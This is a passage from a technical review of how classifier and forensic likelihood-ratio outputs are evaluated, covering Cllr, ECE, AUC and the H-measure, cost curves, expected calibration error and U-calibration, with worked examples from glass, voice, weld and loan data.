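Ramos and colleagues tried the plot on glass from 165 car and building windows, collected at the Institute of Forensic Research in Krakow. They had four fragments from each window and seven chemical measurements of each fragment. They compared two fragments from each window with the other two, for 165 same-source comparisons, and paired every window with every other, for 13,530 different-source comparisons.

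They compared three ways of calculating the ratio. None was better than a ratio of 1 at every prior.

| Method | Worse than no evidence at priors above |
|---|---|
| Three measurements (sodium, silicon and calcium) | 0.80 |
| All seven, modelled in small groups | 0.67 |
| All seven, modelled together | 0.50 |

The harm occurred at high priors because some fragments from the same window received extremely low ratios. A court that already had good reason to link the suspect to the window could have wrongly rejected that link. Ramos and colleagues set the lowest possible ratio at one in a trillion. At even prior odds, a same-window comparison with that ratio has a penalty of about 40 bits. With only 165 same-window comparisons, one such error adds 0.12 to Cllr, so a few unusual windows can determine where the curves cross.

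The two methods that used all seven measurements discriminated better, but their calibration was so poor that the method that used only three had the lowest ECE throughout. Ramos and colleagues chose that method for their example case. Vergeer proves that several common types of method, including some that critics want to ban, improve on the prior alone, even though they give different ratios for the same evidence. His proof assumes that every method is well calibrated, so it does not cover the two methods that used all seven measurements.

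Laboratories can reduce the damage by limiting the ratios they report. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* (2026) keeps them between 1/1,000 and 1,000, which at even prior odds limits the penalty for any one error to about 10 bits. There is also a statistical reason for a limit. *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (2022) concludes that its test of a voice comparison system supports ratios into the thousands in favour of the same speaker, but not far beyond.

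### A test on voices

Ramos-Castro and colleagues found a similar conflict between discrimination and calibration in 2006, using 10,618 trials from NIST's 2005 speaker evaluation. To calculate a ratio for a suspect, an expert needs to know how much the scores vary between recordings of that person. Real cases may have very few recordings, so the researchers allowed only two scores from each suspect and compared three ways of estimating this variation.

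The first method used the variation found in other speakers. The second started from that general pattern and adjusted it towards the suspect's two scores. The third kept the average of the suspect's scores and calculated the spread with a formula based on comparisons with different speakers.

The equal error rates were 8.35, 7.55 and 8.24 percent, and NIST's detection costs were almost identical, at 0.0298, 0.0295 and 0.0296. The third method was slightly better than the first by both measures but had the worst Cllr of the three, because the formula did not reproduce how suspects' voices vary. Ramos-Castro and colleagues concluded that the second method was best, since it discriminated well and was well calibrated.

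### What values do laboratories report?

Cllr has since become common in forensic research, though not in every field. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) covers 136 publications on automated or partly automated likelihood-ratio systems from 2006 to 2022. Of these, 80 reported Cllr, and 45 of the 80 also reported its value after recalibration. Cllr appeared in 93 percent of the publications on speaker recognition and in none of those on DNA analysis. One possible reason is that good DNA samples discriminate so well that Cllr would be almost zero for every method, but van Lierop and colleagues also suspect habit.

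The reviewers hoped to learn what counts as a good value but could not. The best results on each dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face comparison. Most were below 0.4 for materials such as glass and paint, and around 0.6 for signatures. Even the best system on one face dataset, at 1.66, did far worse than always reporting a ratio of 1. The reviewers warn that the choice of dataset may affect these figures more than the choice of method.

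Laboratories that need a pass threshold set their own. In *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* (Ramos, Haraksim and Meuwly, 2016), a new fingermark method had to reach a Cllr of about 0.16, the value for an older method on simulated marks. The new method passed, scoring 0.14 on the simulated marks and 0.165 on marks from real cases. The threshold ensures that the new method is about as good as the old one, but it isn't based on a court's priors or costs.

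### Would a court use the ratio this way?

Judges and jurors seldom state a numerical prior, and many would refuse to. Ramos and colleagues concede in the 2013 paper that courts are not ready for ECE and propose it mainly for checking methods in the laboratory. Such checks don't require anyone to state a prior. If a method does better at every prior than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1, it will on average help a court, whatever the court's prior is.

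If a method fails that test, Ramos and colleagues (2018) suggest that the examiner can at least warn the court about the harmful range. Such warnings are easy to get wrong. In an example involving glass, they convert base-10 log prior odds of −2.5 into a prior of 0.032 instead of 0.0032.

One weakness in the defence of laboratory use is that ECE measures the quality of posteriors that follow from Bayes' rule. If jurors treat a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as near certainty, or ignore it, their beliefs will differ from the posteriors in the test. A low ECE is then poor evidence about verdicts, even though it is good evidence about the expert's ratios.

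Another objection is that Cllr gives most of its weight to situations unlike a criminal trial. If a court has a prior of 0.5 and thinks a wrong link is 100 times as bad as a missed one, its effective prior is about 0.01. Cllr gives very little weight to priors that low, which also arise in the search for rare targets. Van Lierop and colleagues also note that Cllr treats misleading evidence for and against the suspect symmetrically, and that it is debatable whether this is appropriate in forensic work.

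Publishing the whole ECE plot answers only part of this objection. The plot varies the prior, but at each prior it uses the logarithmic score's weights for costs. At a prior of 0.6, the overconfident detector has an ECE of 0.67, well below the 0.97 for a ratio of 1. Yet a positive report would raise the court's probability to 0.993, just above its threshold of 0.990, when the correct probability is 0.93. If a missed link has a cost of 1, following the detector would give the court an average cost of 4.06, while ignoring it would give 0.60. An evaluator worried about wrongful convictions should therefore also plot the cost of decisions at high thresholds.

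### Does the test resemble the case?

All these results apply to the material tested. As Ramos and colleagues point out, a method that works on window glass may not work on glass from bottles and jars. Changing the prior in the formula doesn't correct for this difference in material, because it isn't label shift.

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends that each test pair contain one recording with the same kind of conditions as the questioned recording in the case and another with the same kind of conditions as the known speaker's recording. The speakers should represent the relevant population, and none should have been used to train the system. Whether the test data match the case closely enough is a subjective judgement, and the expert should tell the court so and explain the basis for it. An expert who can't find or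 create suitable test data should not compare the recordings.

These recommendations make it harder to compare laboratories, since each case may need its own test. Van Lierop and colleagues want researchers to use shared public datasets so that differences in Cllr reflect the methods. A shared dataset can show which of two systems is better under the conditions it covers. But a court also needs to know how well the system performs on recordings like the ones in its case, such as a muffled call from a moving car, so the expert still needs test material of the same kind.

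## The dispute over the area under the ROC curve: weights nobody chose

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is one of the most popular scores in machine learning. Unlike the scores that forensic scientists use, it does not get worse when a system overstates its evidence. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. AUC was the most common measure of yes-or-no classifiers at the conference on health, and second to accuracy at the other two. Fewer than 15 percent of the papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5 percent used the logarithmic score.

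AUC looks neutral because computing it requires no costs, base rate or threshold. In 2009 the statistician David Hand proved that it can be read as an average over users with different costs, and that the mix of users changes from one classifier to the next. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters.

### The curve and its area

Someone has to pick a threshold before a classifier's scores can be turned into decisions. As before, h is the share of events on which the user acts (the hit rate) and f is the false-alarm rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots h against f as the threshold falls from above the highest score to the lowest. It starts at (0, 0), where the user never acts, and ends at (1, 1), where the user always acts. If the scores are uninformative, the curve follows the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. A perfect classifier has an area of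 1.

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, counting a tie as half. For the detector that is right 90 percent of the time, the event gets a positive report and the non-event a negative one in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of pairs. Another 18 percent are ties, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

This calculation uses only the order of the outputs, so the calibrated and overconfident versions of the detector have the same AUC, even though the overconfident one does harm at low priors. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs three sets of probabilities that all have an AUC of 0.825. Their calibration slopes, the factors by which to multiply the stated log-odds to fit the outcomes, are 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. The first set is much too moderate and the last much too extreme.

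If one ROC curve lies above another everywhere, its classifier is better for every user who picks a suitable threshold. But curves often cross. Provost and colleagues compared classifiers on ten datasets in 1998 and found only one dataset where a single classifier beat all the others at every threshold. When curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights given to different thresholds, as it does with Murphy diagrams.

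### The costs implicit in AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, worked out which weights AUC uses. Suppose a classifier is calibrated and a user with cost ratio c acts when the stated probability reaches c. If a false alarm costs c and a miss 1 − c, the average cost per case is

c × (1 − π) × f(c) + (1 − c) × π × m(c),

where f(c) and m(c) are the false-alarm and miss rates at that threshold. Now take the average over a group of users whose thresholds have the same distribution as the classifier's own outputs. Let g₁ be the density of the outputs among events and g₀ the density among non-events. The density among all cases is then g = π × g₁ + (1 − π) × g₀. Because the classifier is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction c of the cases with output c, so

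c × g(c) = π × g₁(c) and (1 − c) × g(c) = (1 − π) × g₀(c).

Multiplying the cost at c by g(c) and substituting these gives

π(1 − π) × [g₁(c) × f(c) + g₀(c) × m(c)].

The last step is to integrate over c. The integral of g₁ × f is the chance that a random non-event has a higher output than a random event, which is 1 − AUC. The integral of g₀ × m is the chance that a random event has a lower output than a random non-event, which is the same thing. The average cost is therefore

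2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

At a given base rate, ranking calibrated classifiers by AUC is the same as ranking them by this average cost. This is a problem because the weighting g differs between classifiers. For a condition with a prior of 0.1, suppose a strict test detects 80 percent of events and never gives a false alarm, while a broad test detects every event but gives false alarms for 20 percent of non-events. Both have an AUC of 0.90 and an average cost of 0.018, but those averages are taken over very different users.

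| Test and report | Calibrated output, used as the threshold | Share of users with that threshold | How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm | Average cost to these users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, positive | 1 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Strict, negative | 0.022 | 92% | 45 | 0.020 |
| Broad, positive | 0.357 | 28% | 1.8 | 0.064 |
| Broad, negative | 0 | 72% | Infinitely | 0 |

The strict test's average cost comes entirely from users who think a miss is 45 times as bad as a false alarm, and the broad test's comes entirely from users who think it is 1.8 times as bad. But how bad it is to miss a cancer doesn't depend on which test the doctor ordered. Hand compares judging the tests this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

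For any particular doctor, the tests are far from equal. The broad test has the lower average cost at thresholds below 0.1, and the strict test has the lower average cost above that. If misses are 19 times as bad as false alarms, the threshold is 0.05, and the average cost is 0.009 with the broad test and 0.019 with the strict one. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the average cost is 0.050 with the broad test and 0.010 with the strict one.

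The proof holds even if the published probabilities are wrong, because Hand assumes that users find the best threshold for their costs, which has the same effect as calibrating the outputs. Real ROC curves have dents at thresholds that are not the best for any user. For such curves, the result applies to the area under the convex hull, which bridges the dents. Bridging them is equivalent to merging groups in the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

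### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to choose one distribution of cost ratios and use it for every classifier. If the average cost under that distribution is K for the classifier and K₀ for the uninformed forecaster, the H-measure is

H = 1 − K / K₀.

H is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a worthless one. With an even spread of cost ratios, H equals the Brier skill score the classifier would have after the best recalibration.

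Hand rejected the uniform distribution as a default because it gives extreme cost ratios as much weight as moderate ones. He chose the Beta(2, 2) distribution, 6c(1 − c), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. He conceded that this choice is arbitrary but defended it as a common standard. He advised researchers who know which error is worse to use a lopsided distribution and to report the default as well, so that others can compare results.

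The default fits rare events poorly, since people often act on them at low probabilities. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos replaced it with a weight proportional to c^π × (1 − c)^(1−π), which peaks at c = π. The table applies each set of weights to the strict and broad tests at a prior of 0.1.

| Measure | Strict test | Broad test | Weight on thresholds below 0.1 |
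|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 92% for the strict test, 72% for the broad one |
| H, 2009 default | 0.80 | 0.19 | 2.8% |
| H, even spread | 0.78 | 0.29 | 10% |
| H, 2012 default | 0.78 | 0.35 | 15% |

All three versions of H strongly favour the strict test, although a doctor with a threshold of 0.05 should choose the broad one. The 2012 default helps the broad test only a little. It also rests on the doubtful assumption that missing an event is likely to be worse the rarer the event is. The default centres on costs set in inverse proportion to the size of each class, a practice Hand himself had criticised in 2009 as a choice of convenience. Using one distribution makes the comparison consistent, but the costs can still be wrong for the people who will use the classifier.

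H doesn't measure calibration either. It assumes that every user finds the best threshold, so the calibrated and overconfident versions of the 90 percent detector have the same H.

### Cost curves

In 2000, Chris Drummond and Robert Holte proposed a way to display costs directly. The horizontal axis of their cost curve is the effective prior, π′, which combines the base rate and the two error costs in one number. The vertical axis is the error rate at that prior, π′ × m + (1 − π′) × f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false positive rate. A fixed threshold has a single m and a single f, so its cost is a straight line from f on the left to m on the right. The cost curve follows the lowest line at each point, so it shows the cost to users who always pick the best threshold.

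For the 90 percent detector, the cost curve's height is the smallest of 0.1, π′ and 1 − π′, which is the limit derived earlier for calibrated systems. Each point on an ROC curve corresponds to one line on the cost plot. The ROC curve shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms, while the cost curve directly shows at which operating points one classifier beats another, and by how much.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, point out that H is a rescaled area under this curve, except that Hand replaced the even weights and kept the base rate separate from the costs. They think neither change is better justified than the original.

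However, merging the base rate with the costs makes it harder for an evaluator to choose sensible weights, even though it loses nothing when a user has to make a decision, as Brümmer's proof about effective priors shows. Half of the merged axis, from 0.5 to 1, always corresponds to cost ratios below the base rate, so even weights on that axis put half the total weight on thresholds below 0.1 if the base rate is 0.1, and below 0.01 if it is 0.01. An evaluator can usually estimate the base rate from data, while the costs are a matter of judgement. Someone who knows the base rate but is unsure of the costs has no reason to let the base rate determine how the costs are weighted. With even weights on the merged axis, the strict and broad tests tie again, because the area under each one's cost curve is 0.083.

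Merging the costs and the base rate into one number also hides which of them changed. The curve stays valid when the costs change, but when the base rate changes it stays valid only under label shift. The plot also doesn't show how much is at stake. Suppose one user has a prior of 0.5 and equal costs, and another has a prior of 0.01 and considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Both have an effective prior of 0.5, where the 90 percent detector's curve has a height of 0.1. If a false alarm costs each user 1, the average cost per case is 0.10 for the first user and 0.198 for the second.

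### How users choose their thresholds

Flach and colleagues also dispute the assumption that users pick the best threshold. The best threshold in one sample may not be the best in the next, and many users never look for it. They consider users who take the score of a randomly chosen case as their threshold, whatever their costs. If cost ratios are spread evenly and we double all costs, so that equal costs give the ordinary error rate, the average cost is

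2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2.

The costs and the procedure are now the same for every classifier, and at a given base rate a higher AUC always means a lower average cost.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, extend this to other ways of setting a threshold and find that each leads to a familiar measure. They illustrate this with two models tested on the same data. A naive Bayes model has the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but a decision tree has the better Brier score.

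| How a user with cost ratio c decides | Measure that gives the average cost | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at 0.5 or above, whatever c is | Error rate | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Acts at c or above, trusting the probabilities | Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Acts on the top-ranked cases, a share 1 − c of the total | AUC, rescaled | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Acts at the best threshold for c | Refinement loss | 0.095 | 0.209 |

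Refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that remains after the best relabelling. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives the exact split. If the event happens in a fraction r of the cases with stated probability q, the refinement loss is the average of r(1 − r) and the calibration loss is the average of (q − r)². For the overconfident detector at a prior of 0.5, the refinement loss is 0.0900 and the calibration loss is 0.0081. Tasche notes that recalibrating a score will not recover the information lost when a model gives the same score to cases it could have told apart.

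The table is more useful for choosing between the two models than either AUC or the Brier score alone. The naive Bayes model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. It is the better choice for a team that can recalibrate it, while the decision tree is better for people who will use the outputs as they are.

The argument only partly answers Hand. It shows that AUC can be an average cost under rules that are the same for every classifier, but someone who cares about costs would seldom follow those rules. Taking a random case's score as the threshold ignores costs. Acting on a share 1 − c of cases accounts for costs but ignores the base rate, so a user with equal costs acts on half of all cases even if the event happens in 1 percent of them. At that base rate, a classifier that ranks every case perfectly has an average cost of 0.323 under this rule. A user with no classifier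 who either never acts or always acts, whichever costs less, has an average cost of 0.0099.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a version that incorporates the base rate into c. In that version, the average cost is 1/12 for a perfect ranking and 1/4 with no classifier. These values are more reasonable, though the best thresholds would reduce the cost of a perfect ranking to zero. They recommend the Brier score when a model's probabilities are reliable, refinement loss when users can find good thresholds from the ROC curve, and AUC when neither condition holds.

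Baranovski (2026) concludes in *One Curve, Different Weights* that AUC treats all models alike when used as a measure of ranking, but not when used as an average over cost thresholds. On this view, Hand's objection holds for users who will set a threshold according to their costs, but not for those who only need a ranking.

### Filling a fixed number of places

A ranking is enough when the number of actions is fixed in advance, as when a hospital has eight intensive-care beds or a lender has the money for three loans. Replacing a non-event with an event among the chosen cases then removes one false alarm and one miss, which is an improvement however much each error matters. The best classifier is therefore the one that selects the most events, even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

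Flores and colleagues therefore recommend counting the events among the top K cases if K, the number of places, is known, and using AUC if it isn't. For the second situation, Hand gives the expected share of events found as π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, assuming the user is equally likely to act on any share of the population from 0 to 100 percent.

Few organisations are that uncertain about their capacity, and AUC can mislead the rest. In Baranovski's example, two models rank the same ten loan applicants, five of whom will repay (R) and five of whom will default (D).

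| Model | Applicants from highest to lowest score | AUC | Repayers among the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R D R R R D R D D D | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | R R R D D D R D R D | 0.72 | 3 |

Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, but a lender with money for three loans only lends to the top three applicants and should use model B.

### One curve with different weights

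Baranovski shows that AUC and the Brier score are both built on averages of the Youden index, J = h − f, where h is the share of events the user acts on and f is the share of non-events the user acts on. J is also the peak economic value of a yes-or-no weather warning. AUC is 0.5 plus the average of J with equal weight on every share of cases acted on. For a calibrated forecaster, the Brier skill score is the average of J with equal weight on every probability threshold. If the forecaster isn't calibrated, the Brier score adds a penalty for the error in the probabilities.

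The strict and broad tests each have only one useful cutoff, between their negative and positive reports, and J is 0.8 for both. AUC gives that cutoff a weight of one half for any test with two possible results, so both tests score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. The Brier skill score weights the cutoff by the distance between the two calibrated probabilities, because only users with thresholds between them follow the test. The strict test's probabilities are 0.022 and 1, so it scores 0.978 × 0.8 = 0.78. The broad test's are 0 and 0.357, so it scores 0.357 × 0.8 = 0.29. These Brier skill scores match the values of H for an even spread of costs.

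If the user's policy is known, Baranovski recommends comparing models by the value of J under that policy. For the lender with three loans, J is 0.2 for model A and 0.6 for model B. This comparison requires neither probabilities nor explicit costs, but it still implies a cost ratio, because J gives equal value to a given share of events and the same share of non-events. That is right only if c equals the base rate. Baranovski acknowledges this and suggests multiplying f by a cost factor where the costs are known.

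The factor can reverse the result. Suppose the lender instead approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above 70 percent. In another of Baranovski's examples, the lender then approves one repayer and no defaulters using one model, so J is 0.2, and three repayers and one defaulter using a rival, so J is 0.4. The rival adds two good loans and one bad one, so it is better only if a default costs less than twice the profit on a good loan. A default can lose the lender most of the money lent, while a good loan earns only the interest, so many lenders should probably prefer the model with the lower J.

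## Neural network classifiers: calibration error against decision cost

AUC doesn't measure whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate, so many machine-learning papers add a metric that does, usually the expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls ECE the most common calibration metric. ECE has the opposite fault to AUC, because a classifier can have a perfect ECE without giving its users any information.

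### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The gap in each bin is the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the fraction of cases in which the event happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

Suppose a neural network inspects photographs of 1,000 welds, 200 of which are faulty, and its outputs fall into three bins.

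| Stated probability of a fault | Welds | Faulty welds | Observed fraction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 35 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 135 | 0.675 | 0.275 |

The network's ECE is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.275 = 0.093. The uninformed forecaster gives every weld a probability of 0.20. It has a single bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0.

The network nevertheless leads to lower decision costs for many users. If a false alarm and a missed fault each cost 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the user repairs the 200 welds marked 0.95. The result is 65 false alarms and 65 misses, for a cost of 130. With the uninformed forecaster, the same user repairs nothing and misses all 200 faults, for a cost of 200. If a miss costs 3 and a false alarm still costs 1, the threshold is 0.25 and the user of the network also repairs the welds marked 0.40. The cost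 is then 240 with the network and 600 with the uninformed forecaster.

Ferrer and Ramos list further problems with ECE. It uses the same test cases to find the observed fractions and to measure the gaps, so in a small test, chance differences look like miscalibration. When they simulated 400 cases whose stated probabilities were exactly right, ECE still showed a small error. For tasks with more than two classes, the usual version of ECE checks only the probability of the most likely class.

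### Scores relative to the uninformed forecaster

Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging probabilities by a normalised expected score, which is the average of a proper score divided by the uninformed forecaster's average. The weld network has a Brier score of 0.115 against 0.160 for the uninformed forecaster, so its normalised score is 0.72. Its logarithmic score is 0.433 against 0.500, which gives 0.86. A value above 1 means the probabilities are worse on average than the base rate alone, in which case the developer should recalibrate the system or discard it.

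Papers that report ECE usually add the error rate or AUC to assess discrimination. Ferrer and Ramos object that if one system has the lower ECE and another the lower error rate, readers can't tell from those two numbers which system to use. A proper score reflects both calibration and discrimination in one number.

They would use calibration measures only when developers need to know whether another calibration step would help. For this they use the calibration loss described earlier, but fit the correction to different cases from the ones they score. If nobody can change the system, they see no practical use for measuring its calibration.

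One simulation of 100,000 cases with known correct probabilities compared two classifiers. One was made overconfident by doubling the log-odds, and the other was perfectly calibrated but had a harder version of the task. The two had the same normalised logarithmic score, but the Brier score favoured the overconfident one. The overconfident classifier made fewer errors when false positives and false negatives cost the same, but it did worse at extreme thresholds, which have less weight in the Brier score.

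They then tested real systems for speech, text and images. The table gives some of the results. In the two image rows, ECE is for the most likely class. GPT-2 is an early language model, and ResNet-20 and RepVGG are image-recognition networks.

| Task and system | ECE | Normalised logarithmic score | The same after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same speaker or not, Australian recordings | 0.086 | 1.97 | 0.008 |
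| Same speaker or not, "Speakers in the Wild" | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Positive or negative text, GPT-2 with four examples | 0.348 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Positive or negative text, GPT-2 with no examples | 0.273 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Ten kinds of object, ResNet-20 | 0.039 | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| Ten kinds of object, RepVGG | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.074 |

On the Australian recordings, the system had about the same ECE as the weld network, but its score was twice as bad as the uninformed forecaster's. Only about 2 percent of the pairs came from the same speaker, so the ECE of 0.086 was about four times the base rate. The system discriminated almost perfectly, and recalibration removed over 99 percent of its score. A reader could not have judged from ECE alone how serious the miscalibration was or how much recalibration would help.

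The image results support the claim that a miscalibrated system can be better than a well-calibrated one. RepVGG without recalibration scored 0.092, which was better than the 0.101 for ResNet-20 with recalibration, even though recalibration had cut ResNet-20's ECE to 0.008. RepVGG also had lower costs at all three operating points that Ferrer and Ramos tried.

Whether to give GPT-2 four examples in its prompt depends on whether someone can recalibrate it. With the examples, it did worse than the uninformed forecaster before recalibration, but better than the version without examples once both were recalibrated.

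### Replacing the test set's base rate

A test set often contains a far higher proportion of events than the system will meet in use. Ferrer and Ramos correct for this as speaker recognition researchers do, by averaging the penalties within each class and weighting the two averages by π and 1 − π, where π is the base rate expected in use rather than the fraction of events in the test set. The result estimates the score the same outputs would get at that base rate if the change is a pure label shift.

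For the weld network, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.978 for faulty welds and 0.296 for sound ones. In a factory where 2 percent of welds are faulty, the expected score is 0.02 × 0.978 + 0.98 × 0.296 = 0.310. The uninformed forecaster, now stating 0.02, scores 0.098. The network's normalised score rises from 0.86 in the test to 3.2 in the factory.

The reweighting leaves the stated probabilities unchanged, which is right for a user who cannot adjust them. A user who can should also correct their odds for the new base rate with Elkan's formula. This lowers the normalised score to 1.23, which is still above 1 because the network was already overconfident. Using the likelihood ratio observed in the test for each bin as well lowers the score to 0.76. The photographs are as informative in the factory as in the test, but a user who takes the original probabilities at face value would do better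 to ignore them.

### Users who cannot recalibrate

Even at the original base rate, a normalised score below 1 doesn't mean that every user of the weld network benefits from it. Suppose a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, because repairing a weld means stopping production. The threshold is then 0.8, and the user still repairs all 200 welds marked 0.95, including 65 sound ones. If a miss costs 1, the 65 false alarms and 65 missed defects cost 65 × 4 + 65 = 325 in total, while never repairing anything would cost 200.

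The network harms everyone with a threshold between 0.675 and 0.95 or between 0.01 and 0.05. A Murphy diagram would show both ranges, but an average over all thresholds hides them. Ferrer and Ramos accept that a developer who knows the costs should use them directly. But when the forecaster doesn't know the users' costs and the users can't correct the probabilities, the users need to know that acting on a stated probability is safe whatever their threshold.

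*Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a forecasting procedure is calibrated in the long run if and only if no user with bounded payoffs has cause to regret acting on its forecasts. A user has cause for regret if they could have done better by consistently treating some stated probability as a different one.

Hu and Wu turn this into a measure in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). Their calibration decision loss is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if the observed frequencies replaced the stated probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes the measure as actionable, because a low value limits the loss from miscalibration in every such decision. The measure also counts losses to users whom the forecasts help overall. A user with a threshold of 0.35 does much better with the weld network than without it,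 but repairs the welds marked 0.40 when only 30 percent of them are faulty, so relabelling them would save this user money too.

*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) objects to measuring calibration with proper scores because a model can score well through accuracy alone, as RepVGG did. That is a reason to use the score when choosing between systems, but the objection is fair for a user who must use the probabilities as given and wants to know whether they can be trusted.

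### U-calibration

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, looked for a condition weaker than calibration that still protects every user. They begin with an event that happens half the time and a forecaster that always states 0 or 1 and is right 80 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the uninformed forecaster's 0.25. A user with a threshold of 0.1 gains 0.9 by acting when the event happens and loses 0.1 by acting when it doesn't. Not acting has the opposite payoffs. This user gains 0.3 per case by following the forecaster, but 0.4 by always acting.

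Changing the score doesn't solve the problem. For any bounded proper score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster that ties with the uninformed forecaster on that score but does worse on another. The forecaster again states only 0 or 1, and they adjust its error rate until the two tie. They then construct a second score that keeps the penalties for stating 0 or 1 but lowers the uninformed forecaster's penalty. If the first score is the Brier score, that penalty falls from 0.25 to almost 0.

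They therefore consider all the scores at once. For a given score, the forecaster's regret is its total penalty minus the total penalty for stating the period's actual base rate every time. (This regret is narrower than the one in *Proper Calibeating* because it compares the forecasts only with the base rate.) The U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper score whose values lie between −1 and 1. If this error is small, no user with bounded stakes does much worse with the forecasts than with the base rate.

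Checking every score would be impossible, but checking every threshold gives the largest regret to within a factor of two. By Schervish's theorem, any bounded proper score is a weighted sum of the costs of yes-or-no decisions. With the costs that Kleinberg and colleagues use, which are twice those in a Murphy diagram, the weights sum to at most 2. The regret under any such score is therefore at most twice the largest regret at a single threshold.

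For the weld network, the worst threshold is just below 0.95. The average cost there is 0.065 with the network and 0.010 with the uninformed forecaster. Doubling the difference gives 0.11, so the U-calibration error is between 0.11 and 0.22 per weld.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the regret of any bounded user is at most four times the calibration error, which they define like ECE but with a separate bin for every stated value. This partly answers critics who say that ECE lacks meaning for decisions. But the bound is loose. For the weld network it is 0.37 per case, while the worst harm is at most 0.22.

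The converse fails, because a forecaster can have a large calibration error and harm nobody. Suppose an event happens on half of all days and the forecaster states 0.5 every day, so the calibration error is 0. If each forecast then moves towards the correct outcome by a different amount, never more than 0.001, every forecast improves slightly and no user can be worse off. But each stated value now occurs only once and is almost 0.5 away from the outcome, so the calibration error rises to about 0.5 per day. The binned ECE is about 0.5 if a bin boundary falls at 0.5, but almost 0 if a single bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

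### Forecasting for every user at once

U-calibration, the weaker condition, is also easier to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues study a forecaster who sees only past outcomes and must do well on any sequence, even one chosen to make the forecasts fail. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, total calibration error over T days must grow at least as fast as T^0.528, which is faster than √T. Kleinberg and colleagues' forecaster keeps expected U-calibration error to a multiple of √T, so the average per day shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. No forecaster could guarantee a better rate, even to a single user whose costs were known.

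The forecaster draws each forecast at random from a distribution around the fraction of past days on which the event happened. The distribution is chosen so that a user at any threshold acts with exactly the probability that Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, would choose for that user's costs. The forecasts need some randomness because, if they followed a fixed rule, an opponent could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 0.5 and prevent it otherwise.

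For events with K possible outcomes, the original guarantee was a multiple of K√T. In *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2024) improved this to a multiple of √(KT) and proved that no forecaster can do better in the worst case, except by a constant factor.

A forecaster with a guarantee for every user can still give some users worse forecasts than necessary. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider the 2023 forecaster in a place where it never rains. Over 10,000 days, it has at least a 12 percent chance of forecasting certain rain on each of days 2 to 101. This produces a Brier regret of order √T, while forecasting the past average keeps it to order log T. Frongillo and colleagues add noise that shrinks as outcomes accumulate. Their forecaster achieves regret of roughly √T for every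 bounded proper score and log T for smooth ones such as the Brier score.

In *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration*, Dewasurendra (2026) gets the best possible rates for both with a simpler rule. If it has rained on 3 of 10 days, the forecaster draws its next probability from a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7, which has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. After 300 rainy days in 1,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.014. For any one bounded score, the expected regret is at most 4√(KT). The proof doesn't cover the largest regret over all scores in a single run, which would be a stronger guarantee.

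Kleinberg and colleagues show that if forecasts are miscalibrated, some user could gain by consistently replacing one action with another, even if the U-calibration error is low. This matters most when an opponent controls the outcome and can exploit the user's habits, as in a game. They see no obvious benefit in requiring full calibration for weather forecasts. Hu and Wu have since found a forecasting method that also limits how much any user could gain by switching actions in this way, with a bound only a logarithmic factor worse than √T.

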